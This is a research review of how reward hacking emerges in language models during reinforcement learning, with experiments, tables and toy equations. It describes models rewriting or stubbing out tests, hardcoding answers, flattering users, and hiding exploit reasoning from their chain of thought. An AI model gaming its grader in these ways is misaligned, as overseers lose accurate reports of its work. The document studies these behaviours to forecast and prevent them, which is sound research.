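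EleutherAI first tried reinforcement learning on Qwen 3 models, mainly those with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The team varied the hyperparameters and the mix of exploit types, and in some runs let the model revise its first attempt after feedback. Hacking grew very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told the model to look for hacks. In one run, the gap between the rewards from the defective grader and the secure grader grew about five times more slowly than the reward itself. Even this gap overstates the hacking, because many honest attempts with bugs also passed the defective graders' limited tests.

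The simple models predict that a takeover will happen eventually but not how much training it will take, so this result doesn't refute them. Still, no takeover appeared in any training run that EleutherAI could afford.

The team then fine-tuned models to imitate 371 examples of 13 exploit types and tested them on the other 13 types. When prompted to find exploits, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of them. Without that prompt, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25% of the held-out cases, while Qwen exploited fewer than 5%. EleutherAI suspects that Qwen 3 models tend not to carry a propensity to hack from one coding problem to another, and that this is why they learned to hack so slowly under reinforcement learning.

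Weak transfer between types of hack could have an effect of the right size. Suppose a policy produces one rewarded hack per step, spread evenly over 26 types. Onset, defined as a rise of five percentage points, would come near step 280 if all types reinforce one another and near step 8,000 if none do, according to the line that Lyu and colleagues fitted to their judge-model runs. That line comes from a different model and task, so these numbers indicate only the scale of the effect.

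The conjecture needs narrowing because *SimHack* also used Qwen 3 models, and in that study a single loophole spread across programming problems until at least half of the rollouts were hacks. If weak transfer held Qwen back in djinn, it must have been between kinds of exploit rather than between problems.

A low initial rate of hacking would also explain the slow start, without any assumption about transfer. Both explanations fit the finding that hacking began when prompts asked for it. The comparison between model families used different models from those in the reinforcement learning runs, so nobody has yet shown weak transfer and slow hacking in the same model. Training on prompts that all have the same loophole would help separate the explanations. Hacking should take off much sooner in that setup if weak transfer is the cause, but should still be slow if hacking is too rare at the start.

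### A few hacking examples in the fine-tuning data

*Countdown-Code* examines where the initial tendency to hack comes from. The model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, for example 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10. It receives a solution file and a test file and returns both, so it can rewrite the test or change the target instead of solving the problem. The training reward depends on the test and on formatting. The researchers check the arithmetic separately, so they can count hacks exactly.

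When the researchers trained eight models directly with reinforcement learning, only two learned to hack. They then fine-tuned the others on solutions from a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini, which had sometimes rewritten the test when it couldn't find an answer. They kept every solution that passed the test, as is common practice, so the data included about 190 hacks, the 1.2% mentioned earlier.

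After this fine-tuning the models still hacked at a rate near zero, but reinforcement learning then raised it quickly, to peaks of 80% to 90% for Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B. When the researchers removed the hacking examples before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B, its hacking stayed near zero for the whole run, so those few examples caused the increase.

Hacking emerged about as fast as the judge-model runs would suggest. If a fine-tuned model hacks at the 1.2% rate of its examples, a step with 32 prompts and eight rollouts per prompt contains about three hacks, and the fitted line puts onset near step 90. *Countdown-Code* reports that the models learned to exploit the test within 100 steps. But the share of hacks in the examples can't by itself explain when hacking emerges, because Llama 3.1 8B was fine-tuned on the same examples and never started hacking.

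The researchers fine-tuned three smaller models on 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks. As the bandit model predicts, Llama 3.2 3B ended near 80% hacking in all three cases, and a higher share of hacks only got it there sooner. Two 3B Qwen2.5 models ended at 19% and 40% hacking with the 5% share, and at about 45% to 52% with the higher shares. One possible reason is that hacks compete with equally rewarded honest solutions, as in *SimHack*. Once a model gets full reward on nearly every problem, whether by hacking or by solving it honestly, training does little to push it further toward hacking, and the final split depends on where it started.

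The researchers then tested for transfer on two programming benchmarks, HumanEval and the harder LeetCodeDataset. They showed the models up to three tests per problem and kept the rest hidden. Another language model labeled a solution as a hack if it copied values from the visible tests or returned constants chosen to pass them. The rates below are shares of the solutions that passed the visible tests.

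| Model | HumanEval, before | HumanEval, after RL | LeetCode, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 4% | 41% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3% | 38% | 14% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3% | 17% | 10% |

The "before" figure for Qwen3-8B was measured after fine-tuning, so reinforcement learning accounts for that entire rise. The other "before" figures come from the original models. A loss of honest ability would also raise these shares, because fewer honest solutions would pass. But for a share to rise from 3% to 38% with the number of hacks unchanged, a model would have to lose about 95% of its honest passes.

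The hacks also changed form. In the arithmetic task, Qwen2.5-7B hacked almost exclusively by making the test function return "true", the trick in its fine-tuning examples. On HumanEval, it hardcoded answers instead. *Countdown-Code* concludes that the models generalize a disposition to exploit imperfect rewards rather than a particular technique.

The best support for this comes from runs that penalized hacks during the arithmetic training. With the largest penalty, Qwen2.5-7B's hacking rate fell from 38% to 15% on HumanEval and from 14% to 3% on LeetCode. Since the penalty applied only to the arithmetic task, much of the hardcoding must have come from rewarding a different exploit. The remaining 15% on HumanEval is well above the original 3% on that benchmark, so either the hacks that survived the penalty or some other part of the training also contributed.

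It is unclear how general this disposition is, because the HumanEval prompts had the same two-file format and told the model that only passing the test would count. In one HumanEval hack, Qwen2.5-7B returned the constant 1 with a comment about overriding the implementation, much like the comments in its arithmetic hacks. A takeover can also be narrow, with the update tying hacking to a particular instruction. When the training prompts openly described the loophole, two models hacked on nearly every problem, but they almost stopped when the researchers removed the description.

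### Transfer between flattery, length and code

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested transfer between three exploits that have less in common: agreeing with users who are wrong (sycophancy), padding answers (length bias), and cheating on unit tests (code gaming). They trained a policy to exploit a reward model, a network that scores responses by how much people would probably like them, and also rewarded the policy for escaping a detector. They trained it on one kind of exploit until it converged, then measured all three.

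| Hacking measured | Before training | Trained on sycophancy | Trained on length bias | Trained on code gaming | Trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 36.2% | 72.4% | 41.8% | 58.7% | 68.9% |
| Length bias | 8.1% | 35.2% | 52.3% | 31.4% | 78.1% |
| Code gaming | 4.2% | 28.3% | 22.6% | 61.3% | 59.7% |

Every kind of training raised every kind of hacking, which a model with separate arms can't explain. But training on code gaming raised sycophancy 62% as much as training on sycophancy did, and length bias only 15% as much. So the results also don't fit a single tendency that raises all exploits equally.

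How similar two exploits look inside the reward model doesn't predict how much learning one will make the policy use the other. Sycophantic and padded answers produce nearly the same activity in the reward model, while code gaming produces a distinct pattern, so a detector trained on sycophancy works well on padding and poorly on code gaming. Yet learning code gaming made the policy more sycophantic than learning padding did. The spread apparently depends on the policy's own shared parameters, which can't be reliably inferred from the reward model's representations.

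Beigi and colleagues interpret the last column as evidence that diverse exploitation compounds, but this is true only of length bias. The other two rates are slightly lower than after training on the corresponding exploit alone. They also report that transfer sped up once hacking in the training domain had leveled off. The kind of coupling in the example of two prompts with one shared number would predict the opposite, because the push on the second prompt fades as hacking saturates on the first. The reward for escaping the detector may have strengthened a general habit of deception, and a run without that reward would show whether the transfer persists.

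Anthropic, the AI company, fine-tuned a model to prefer answers that exploit some known biases of reward models, and the model also became more likely to exploit five other biases that the fine-tuning had left out. But the model had learned about these biases from synthetic documents, so it only had to generalize the willingness to exploit them, which is easier than finding an unknown flaw in a grader.

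### A toolkit or a disposition

In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov used reinforcement learning to train two open-weight models, GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5, on a varied set of coding environments without first teaching them any hacks. The models found flaws on their own and learned to overwrite tests, read out the expected answers and replace software libraries, among many other tricks. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before trying one.

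The trained models also hacked more in new environments, but unevenly. In one, the researchers had planned for the model to hack by getting more processors than it was allowed, but the GPT-OSS model found other hacks. In others, it tried the first exploit it thought of and stopped. In a maze environment, it could have found the reward function by looking through the files. It rarely looked, but when it did, it exploited the function successfully. Yudelson and Ivanov argue that a general drive for reward should produce fairly even gains wherever the reward can be gamed. They conclude that the models learned a set of transferable tricks and a slight drive to use them. They add that a penalty on long responses may have discouraged exploration, and that longer training might have produced a more general drive.

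A single trick can also earn reward on many problems, as a general tendency to look for flaws would. One environment used different kinds of tests for different problems so that no single hack would always work. Both models still found one by replacing the program that runs the tests with a dummy that always reports success. This hack did not become the dominant one, though the researchers think it might have with more training. The predicted delay depends on how widely a behavior earns reward and whether its reinforcement carries over, not on how general the thinking behind it is.

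Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, measured a more general trait they call reward-seeking, which is how strongly a model's behavior depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on invented documents in which graders reward a certain coding style and another authority, such as the user, prefers the opposite. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents with these preferences swapped. The grader gap is the difference in how often the two copies use the style.

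For one of the coding styles, the gap was 33 percentage points in the original GPT-OSS 120B and 86 in a version that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to hack. The gap changed much less in a hacking version of Kimi K2.5. It also trended upward during a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 model, with no comparable rise for the other authorities. A general trait can therefore grow during training. This may not contradict the toolkit interpretation, because Højmark and colleagues told the models what the grader wanted, whereas the model in the maze had to find out. Responsiveness to the grader may transfer more widely than the skill or persistence needed to find new flaws.

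Reward-seeking also does not always lead to hacking. A comment under *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes an OpenAI model that seemed quite reward-seeking, though its rate of successful hacking stayed very low across its training environments.

Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* suggests why models might generalize differently after similar training. The reward depends on the response, not on the reasoning that produced it. If two patterns of reasoning lead to equally rewarded responses, the one that starts out more common increases its lead, like the more probable of two bandit arms with equal rewards. The rewards during training look the same whichever pattern becomes dominant, and the difference appears only on new tasks. A memorized trick and a general search for flaws could compete in this way. That might explain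 how GPT-OSS and Qwen could learn from the same hacks and behave so differently on held-out ones, though Geodesic did not fit its model to real training data. The model also covers only one task. With many tasks, a general pattern has an advantage because it can earn reward on all of them.

### A general pattern against local skills

*Physics of RL* (2026) is a toy model of that situation. In each environment, a rollout either involves reward-seeking, here meaning explicit reasoning about how to get reward, or relies on a local skill learned for that environment. Let $g_i$ be the share of reward-seeking rollouts in environment $i$, $U_i$ their average reward, and $V_i$ the average reward of the rest. The expected reward is

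$$J_i=g_iU_i+(1-g_i)V_i$$

Each of the three quantities lies between 0 and 1 and depends on an underlying number through the S-shaped logistic function: $g_i=\sigma(z_i)$, $U_i=\sigma(x_i)$ and $V_i=\sigma(y_i)$. Plain gradient ascent with transfer between environments then gives

$$\frac{dz_i}{dt}=\alpha_z\sum_j C^{z}_{ij}\,g_j(1-g_j)(U_j-V_j)$$

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt}=\alpha_x\sum_j C^{x}_{ij}\,g_j\,U_j(1-U_j)$$

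$$\frac{dy_i}{dt}=\alpha_y\sum_j C^{y}_{ij}\,(1-g_j)\,V_j(1-V_j)$$

The constants $\alpha$, called learnabilities, set how fast each quantity changes, and $C_{ij}$ is the fraction of an update in environment $j$ that carries over to environment $i$. The first equation is the two-arm law with a reward gap that changes during training. The other two describe skills that improve in proportion to how often the policy uses them. When the reward-seeking pattern is rare, the local skills therefore get almost all the practice.

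In a single environment, reward-seeking can outcompete the local skill in two ways. It may earn more reward from the start and take over before the local skill catches up, or it may start with no advantage but improve quickly enough to overtake the local skill.

With more environments, a rarer general pattern can win. Suppose reward-seeking initially earns 0.5 in each of $N$ environments and the local skill earns 0.2. All learnabilities are 1, the tendency to seek reward transfers fully, and the skills don't transfer at all. While $g$ is small, $1/g$ falls at a rate of about $N(U-V)$, for a total drop of about $1.125N$ by the time the local skills catch up. Reward-seeking takes over if that drop brings $1/g$ near zero, which takes about 90 environments if reward-seeking starts at 1% and about 900 if it starts at 0.1%. With fewer environments, its share rises at first and then declines as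 the local skills overtake it. A two-arm model with a fixed reward gap can't produce this decline.

If reward-seeking is ten times rarer, it needs ten times as many environments, which gives a straight line on logarithmic axes. *Physics of RL* also reports roughly straight lines, including in simulations where environments differ and transfer weakens with the distance between them. The prediction holds if reward-seeking has an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as the local skills.

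Greater diversity of environments can make a takeover by the general pattern possible without making it happen early. The equations add up the updates from all environments, so more environments means more training per unit of time. In a real run with a fixed number of rollouts per step, each environment gets a smaller share of them. The general pattern then grows no faster than before, but the model learns each local skill more slowly, which gives the general pattern more time to take over.

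The model assumes that every rollout falls clearly into one of the two classes, that effects from different environments add up, and that training covers all environments in parallel. It also assumes that task skills learned in rollouts without reward-seeking don't improve reward-seeking rollouts. *Physics of RL* calls this last assumption probably unrealistic. If those skills did carry over, reward-seeking would become dominant more easily.

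One objection in the comments is that the model ignores the resources that skills require. If learning a separate skill for every environment takes a lot of resources, a general pattern that reaches the same reward with fewer should win even if it is very rare at first. But if reward-seeking depends on the local skill in every environment anyway, it only adds to the resources required and shouldn't spread at all. Accounting for resources could therefore shift the model's prediction in either direction.

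Another commenter points out that generality doesn't distinguish reward-seeking from useful abilities such as arithmetic, which also help in many environments. By the same equations, honest problem-solving could be the general pattern that takes over, so a takeover by a general pattern would not by itself be evidence of hacking. A third commenter argues that the model fails to separate whether a policy plans ahead from whether it treats the grading process as something it can influence.

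No published experiment has tested the diversity prediction on trained language models. *Physics of RL* proposes a test. Researchers would fine-tune a model to seek reward at a chosen rate, train it on each environment separately to measure the skills and their transfer, and then train it on sets of environments of different sizes. If the prediction is right, reward seeking should be able to take over from a lower starting rate when the set is larger. Beigi and colleagues compared one domain with three, and Yudelson and Ivanov used many environments, but neither study varied the number of environments while holding the starting rate fixed.

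## Exploits that must be learned before they pay

In the bandit model, an arm yields its full average reward from the first pull. Many exploits yield reward only after the policy has learned to carry them out. For example, if a policy rewrites the tests for its own program and the program fails the new tests, the exploit yields no reward. The policy can try such an exploit many times and still stop before it ever works.

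### Failure, retreat and rebound

Wu and Tang (2026), in *When Reward Hacking Rebounds*, observed this in coding tasks. They used GRPO to train two small open-weight models, Phi-4-mini and Llama 3.2 3B, on medium and hard programming problems. They chose these models because both were released before reinforcement learning on checkable tasks became a standard part of training, so any hacking should come from the new runs. Each of the 200 steps used 16 prompts with 16 rollouts per prompt. A program earned a reward of 0.5 for compiling and another 3 for passing every test. The models could overwrite the function that ran the tests, although nothing in the prompt encouraged them to.

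Hacking went through three phases.

1. In the first ten steps or so, many rollouts rewrote the test function, but most of these attempts failed. The new tests still checked the program, and the program didn't pass them.
2. From about step 10 to step 25, rewriting became less common. The models tried to solve the problems instead and seldom succeeded.
3. After about step 25, rewriting came back in a new form. The replacement function reported success without checking anything, and this version dominated the rest of training.

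The pattern appeared in both models across five random seeds. After training, Phi-4-mini hacked on 99.9% of test problems and Llama on 78.9%. Without access to the test function, they solved 1.2% and 1.9% of the problems, respectively. Copies trained without that access solved 15.2% and 6.8%.

Attempts to rewrite the tests first declined and then took over, which seems to refute the prediction of a steady rise. In the two-arm model, a behavior's log-odds keep moving in one direction on average, so no single selection coefficient can produce both the decline and the rise. Sampling noise is unlikely to have caused the same reversal in every run. The length of the initial decline is less informative, because the learning rate was still ramping up over the first ten steps.

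Reversals also occur in larger models. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom trained models on coding problems whose grader had three known flaws. One run of a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model learned to hack and then lost the behavior.

### Two variants counted as one

A bandit can still explain the rebound if "rewriting the tests" covers two arms with opposite payoffs. Suppose a failing variant starts at 30% of rollouts with a selection coefficient of −0.3, and a working variant starts at 0.1% with +0.25. Honest solving makes up the rest, with a coefficient of 0. Under the replicator equation, the share of all attempts at step $t$ is

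$$\frac{0.3\,e^{-0.3t}+0.001\,e^{0.25t}}{0.699+0.3\,e^{-0.3t}+0.001\,e^{0.25t}}$$

These numbers are an illustration, not measurements.

| Step | Failing variant | Working variant | All attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0.1% | 30% |
| 10 | 2.1% | 1.7% | 4% |
| 25 | 0.01% | 43% | 43% |
| 40 | below 0.01% | 97% | 97% |

The coefficients stay constant during these 40 steps. The working variant grows relative to honest solving at a constant rate from the first step, but the variants' combined share falls at first because the failing variant is much more common and is declining. The combined share is lowest near step 11, at about the time the working variant overtakes the failing one. The prediction of a constant rate of change therefore holds for each variant but not for their sum.

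The example gets the shape right, but its coefficients don't match the experiment's rewards. In the examples that Wu and Tang print, a failed exploit attempt earned 0.5, the same as an honest program that compiles but is wrong. If a share $q$ of honest programs are correct and all of them compile, honest solving earns $0.5+3q$ on average. Failed attempts then trail it by $3q$, and working ones lead it by $3(1-q)$. Coefficients of −0.3 and +0.25 would require honest programs to be correct about 55% of the time. At a more realistic 10%, the lead is nine times the deficit. If the failing variant's coefficient were −0.3, the working one's would be +2.7, and the working variant would be in the majority by step 3, leaving no time for a retreat.

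The plain gradient errs in the other direction. With the same starting shares and $q=0.1$, the logit of honest solving initially rises about 22 times as fast as that of the working variant, because the policy samples honest solving about 700 times as often. The working variant becomes rarer before it becomes more common, and its takeover comes more than ten times as late as the retreat. In the actual runs, the retreat began around step 10 and successful hacking began to spread around step 25. GRPO could plausibly fall between the two laws, since a working hack gets a large advantage when no other rollout in its group solves the problem. A more exact comparison would need the working variant's starting rate, which Wu and Tang do not report.

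The coding runs in *SimHack* have a similar counting problem. Their "hack" label includes rollouts that define a defective test function but still fail, and these earn no reward for passing tests. A policy can therefore have a high initial hacking rate made up mostly of unrewarded attempts. This may be another reason a higher initial rate sometimes went with a later onset. Counting only rewarded hacks, which is closer to the exposure measure from the judge-model runs, would show how much of the reversal the unrewarded attempts explain.

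### Did honest practice improve the hack?

Wu and Tang interpret the second phase differently. They suggest that the models indirectly refined their understanding of what passes by attempting to solve the problems, and that this made a more effective hack possible. In their account, training partly produced the working variant, whereas in the two-variant account the policy could already produce it at the start and training only made it more common.

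Checking whether the working variant already appeared at step 0 would separate the two accounts. The first training batch is too small for this, since its 256 rollouts would usually miss a variant with a rate of 0.1%. A 95% chance of seeing such a variant takes about 3,000 rollouts, far fewer than the roughly one million that *SimHack* sampled before training on a similar loophole. If a large sample contained no working variant, selection alone would have had nothing to amplify at the start.

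If the variant was already present at step 0, selection could have produced the rebound, but honest practice might still have helped. A stricter experiment would run the first 25 steps without updating on any rollout that rewrites the tests. If the working variant still became more common, honest practice must have contributed.

Two experiments by Wu and Tang provide some evidence. In the first, they trained on easy and medium problems instead of medium and hard ones. Phi-4-mini kept solving problems honestly and never entered the third phase. Llama, which solved fewer of the problems, still rebounded. In the second, they capped the number of correct rollouts that could contribute to each update at 50, 40, 30, 20 or 10. In both models, lower caps led to a shorter honest phase and an earlier rebound.

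Wu and Tang conclude that scarce honest reward drives the rebound, which fits the competition between an exploit and the visible task's reward in other runs. But the better hack arrived sooner with a lower cap, even though the policy then learns less from correct solutions. This counts against their suggestion about honest practice, which could still hold if a few correct solutions are enough or if the useful lessons come from failed ones. The two-variant account needs neither assumption, because weaker reinforcement of honest solving gives the working variant a larger relative advantage.

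### Learning about the grader before exploiting it

Counting the two variants separately would show the working one growing. A policy may also learn things about its grader that don't yet change what it submits. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* looks for such learning in Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct, trained with GRPO on programming problems. The training reward was the share of tests passed in an incomplete test program with three exploitable flaws. A complete test program, not used in training, measured real success.

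The researchers call the ability they measure PRIME, after the title of their paper (it has nothing to do with the company Prime Intellect). It has three components:

- correctness self-assessment, or judging whether a solution really does the task;
- proxy recognition, or predicting whether the flawed grader will accept it;
- exploit reasoning, or identifying how a wrong solution could get accepted anyway.

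At each checkpoint, the researchers showed the model the same set of problems and solutions, some honest and some not, without test results or scores, and asked one question per component. Two judge models rated each answer from 0 to 5. Because the solutions never changed, a rise in the ratings had to come from the model. The judges also rated the model's reasoning in ordinary training rollouts. In a third measurement, the researchers compared the network's internal activity before high-rated and low-rated answers, and used the average difference as a direction to track through training.

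| Component | Step at which it appears in internal activity | Step at which it appears in answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness self-assessment | 22 | 27 |
| Proxy recognition | 43 | 47 |
| Exploit reasoning | 96 | 103 |

Sustained hacking began later, at about step 164. The researchers date its start to the first of two consecutive evaluations in which at least 25% of rollouts score high on the flawed grader but near zero on the complete one.

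The first component shows less than its name suggests, because the scoring instructions reward a clear and well-justified verdict on the solution, and the judges don't check that verdict against test results. A confident mistake can therefore score highly. At step 40, well after this component had appeared, the model's reasoning still presented 82% of a fixed set of hacks as correct solutions. By step 200 that figure had fallen to 14%, and the model acknowledged that 74% were wrong. High scores for exploit reasoning are stronger evidence, because the answer must describe a specific mechanism. However, the question mentions a possible mismatch, so the score measures what the model can explain when asked.

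EleutherAI found a similar shift from apparently accidental to deliberate exploits in a model it fine-tuned on examples of hacking. At an early checkpoint, the model's reasoning contained no exploit-related words in 62.5% of 56 successful exploits. At a later checkpoint, the figure was 16.7% of 192. Because the training was supervised, this result supports the idea that accidental exploits come before deliberate ones, but it doesn't show when either would appear under reinforcement learning.

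About a third of the exploit reasoning that appeared under direct questioning was absent from the model's chain of thought, so someone reading only the chain of thought would have missed some of the progress. Golechha and colleagues also found that with a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model more often hacked while claiming in its reasoning to solve the problem.

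### Forecasting beyond the current hack rate

To forecast hacking, the researchers combined the three components into a joint score, the share of known hacks for which all three ratings are at least 4. The joint score passed 35% near step 124, about 40 steps before sustained hacking began. The lead depends on the two thresholds, but they report that the score also crossed first when the 35% threshold was set to nearby values.

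They then sorted 200 checkpoints from before onset by joint score and current hack rate. The table gives the average hack rate 20 steps later.

| Current hack rate | Low joint score | Middle joint score | High joint score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 5% | 18% | 37% |
| 5% to 15% | 12% | 31% | 56% |
| 15% to 30% | 25% | 48% | 63% |

A checkpoint with little visible hacking but a high joint score later hacked more than a checkpoint that was already hacking at a rate of 15% to 30% but had a low score.

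Some of this could come from the width of the categories. A hack rate below 5% may be 0.1% or 4.9%. With a constant selection coefficient of 0.1, the first would reach 0.7% after 20 steps and the second 28%, so the high scores might only mark checkpoints that started near the top of the category. That explanation works less well for the last row. If every low-score checkpoint there started at 15% and every high-score one at 30%, a plain-gradient model that takes the first group to 25% would take the second to 53%, which is below the observed 63%. The joint score therefore probably adds some information.

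Both measures also rise over time. A later checkpoint tends to have a higher joint score and less time left before onset, so the number of training steps might forecast hacking nearly as well as the joint score does. Comparing checkpoints from different runs at the same step and with nearly the same hack rate would show whether the joint score adds information.

Some evidence suggests that the measured abilities contribute to hacking. When the researchers removed all three directions from the network's activity, hacking fell by 26 percentage points, while coding accuracy without a grader fell only from 61% to 59%. Removing the directions also reduced partly correct solutions that passed the flawed tests and increased ordinary failures. The directions therefore seem to affect how the model responds to the grader in general.

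### When the grader changes

At about step 180, with hacking at 40%, the researchers copied the model and continued training the copies with different rewards. With the complete test program as the reward, hacking fell to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, while the joint score stayed near 73%. When they restored the flawed grader after 80 steps, sustained hacking returned in 22 steps. It had taken 164 steps to appear in the original run.

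They see the stable score as consistent with this quick return. But the speed alone doesn't require retained knowledge, because the second climb started from 3%. A plain-gradient model that takes 22 steps to go from 3% to 25% would take 164 steps to get there from about 0.4%. With the square-root law, that starting rate is about 0.09%. Both are ordinary values for a rare exploit. Only the replicator equation gives an implausible starting rate, about seven in a billion. The hack rate at step 0, or the time the original run took to go from 3% to 25%, would show whether the model had retained anything beyond a higher rate of hacking.

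The joint score's stability also limits its use as a warning. Under the complete test program, the score was high for tens of steps with almost no hacking. A high score therefore indicates that hacking is near only while the grader still rewards hacks. The score also doesn't measure how readily a model will use what it can explain. At the end of training, Llama 3 8B Instruct had a higher joint score than Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct (82% against 78%) but a lower hack rate (48% against 65%).

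In three other copies, only one of the three flaws still earned reward. After 60 steps, that flaw accounted for 85% to 91% of all hacks. Its exploit-reasoning score rose 12 to 17 steps before the corresponding hacks did. The ability to explain hacks survived honest training but not training with random rewards, which reduced the joint score from 74% to around 15% over 70 steps.

### Equal hack rates, different futures

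All three growth laws forecast an exploit's future from its current share. That works only if the share describes the whole state of the system, and these experiments suggest at least two reasons it may not. The same number of attempts can include different proportions of working and failing variants, and two policies that hack equally rarely can differ in what they have learned about the grader. An exploit can therefore get closer to taking over while its share stays flat.

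Golechha and colleagues came close to isolating the role of knowledge by fine-tuning four models on about 70,000 invented documents describing three hacks. The models learned what the hacks were but became barely more likely to use them unless the prompt mildly encouraged it. During later reinforcement learning, both Olmo models learned to hack in both of their runs, but the GPT-OSS models did so only when the prompt also described the hacks. A low hack rate before training was therefore a poor predictor of which models would learn to hack. Training the Olmo models on the same flawed grader without the documents would show how much the implanted knowledge contributed.

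The few hacking examples in *Countdown-Code* also left the hack rate near zero but changed the outcome of later training, apparently including which hack appeared. Qwen2.5-7B kept rewriting the tests, as in its examples. Qwen2.5-3B, which learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone, never changed the tests but changed the target number to match something it could compute. Hack rates near zero may still differ slightly, so these results don't prove that knowledge of the hack alone made the difference.

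EleutherAI used importance sampling to try to measure hidden progress while exploits were still too rare to count. The early estimates were far too low, but their slope over the first few checkpoints separated all six cases in which the exploit rate later passed 10% from the ten in which it did not. However, eight of those ten came from models that had never trained on exploits, so the method has not yet been tested on the harder case of a single reinforcement learning run in which some exploits emerge and others don't.

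## Partial hacks and graded reward

In the simple models, a rollout either contains the exploit or it doesn't, but real graders often reward exploits by degree. A judge may give a slightly flattering answer a slightly higher score, and a test program may give some reward for each test passed. One toy environment in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) adds 0.1 to a response's reward for each distinct intensifier (a word such as "very"), up to 0.3. With graded reward, the policy can gain from a weak version of the exploit long before it produces the full one.

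### A ladder with three rungs

Suppose an exploit has three versions. The weak version starts at 1% of rollouts with a selection coefficient of 0.1, the medium version at 0.01% with 0.2, and the full version at one in a million with 0.3. An all-or-nothing exploit has only the full version. The table shows how the shares change under the replicator equation. All figures in this example are illustrative, not measured.

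| Step | No exploit | Weak | Medium | Full | All-or-nothing exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 80% | 16% | 3% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| 40 | 50% | 27% | 15% | 8% | 14% |
| 46 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 50 | 13% | 19% | 28% | 41% | 77% |
| 60 | 1% | 5% | 19% | 76% | 98% |

The ladder's average payoff and the all-or-nothing exploit both reach their midpoints near step 46, but the ladder rises more slowly. It takes about 29 steps to go from 10% to 90% of its maximum payoff, compared with 15 for the all-or-nothing exploit. The ladder's onset also depends on what counts as a hack. Some version of the hack appears in half of the rollouts by step 40, but the full version doesn't appear in half until step 52.

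These figures assume unlimited rollouts. With 256 rollouts per step, a run takes about 3,900 steps on average to sample the all-or-nothing exploit for the first time, but it samples the weak version two or three times per step. Under the replicator equation, then, graded reward mainly removes the wait for the first sample and makes the rise more gradual.

The wait disappears only if reinforcing one version makes the next more likely. If the three versions are unrelated strings, the full one is as rare as the all-or-nothing exploit and takes as long to appear. But suppose they consist of one, two and three uses of the same trick, each with a 1% chance. If training raises that chance to 10%, the chance of three uses rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, even if no rollout has contained all three.

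This link matters even more under the plain gradient. If a single adjustable number controls how many times the policy uses the trick, the ladder reaches its midpoint after about 920 time units, compared with about 3.3 million for an all-or-nothing exploit with one adjustable number. If each version has its own logit instead, the weak version's logit initially rises 50 times as fast as the medium version's, and the policy moves toward the version with the lowest reward.

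### When a partial version gets in the way

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyze when a mediocre response leads to the best one and when it blocks it. Like Lin and colleagues, they use a linear softmax policy. The logit of a response $y$ with features $\phi_y$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}(\phi_y\cdot\theta)=\pi(y)\,A(y)\,\lVert\phi_y\rVert^2+\sum_{z\neq y}\pi(z)\,A(z)\,(\phi_z\cdot\phi_y)$$

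where $A$ is the response's reward minus the policy's average reward. The first term is the push the response gets from its own reward. The sum is the push from all other responses, and a response $z$ with an above-average reward helps $y$ if their features are similar.

The main question is how mistakes in the reward affect training. With exact updates, the average reward never falls, so the logit of a response whose reward is below the starting average always decreases. Such a response generally gains no probability, even if the grader gives it more reward than it deserves. The exception is a response that resembles others with higher rewards.

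They also prove that wrong rewards for rare responses have a negligible effect, but only for a limited time. To keep the policy within a distance $\epsilon$ of the one trained on correct rewards until time $T$, the combined starting probability of those responses must be at most

$$\frac{2\epsilon}{\Delta_r\,e^{10B^2T}}$$

where $\Delta_r$ is the largest reward error and $B$ the length of the longest feature list, treated as a vector. For an exploit that starts at one in a million, with $\Delta_r=B=1$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, this guarantee lasts about one time unit. On the same time scale, the two-arm formula puts the exploit's takeover at about 500,000 units. Shang and colleagues call such errors benign, but an exploit can be negligible throughout the flat phase and still take over later.

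Their central theorem concerns a mediocre response that starts out more likely than the best one. If every response has separate features, the policy first concentrates on the mediocre response, and the best one becomes less likely until the mediocre one has nearly all the probability. When the best response starts at probability $p$, reaching it takes time of at least order $p^{-14/13}$. If the grader gives the mediocre response the lowest reward instead, the time is at most of order $p^{-1}$. At $p=0.001$, the difference in exponents contributes a factor of only 1.7, so the theorem proves that rewarding a mediocre response can slow learning, but not that the delay is always large. The worst-case bound for three arms is much larger, on the order of $p^{-2}$.

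Under-rewarding mediocre work can therefore speed up honest learning. By the same reasoning, rewarding a weak version of an exploit can delay learning of the full version.

Similar features can reverse this result. Under certain conditions on the features, the mediocre response no longer holds the policy back, and if the mediocre and best responses are similar enough, withholding reward from the mediocre one prevents the policy from ever reaching the best one. If their features point in opposing directions, the delay gets longer, and from some starting policies it is permanent. A series of increasingly rewarded exploits therefore speeds up hacking if the exploits are similar, but may slow it down otherwise.

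Shang and colleagues acknowledge that they simplify by using a linear policy, exact gradients instead of sampled ones, and a single prompt. Using exact gradients leaves out the wait before an exploit is first sampled, which is when graded reward helps it most.

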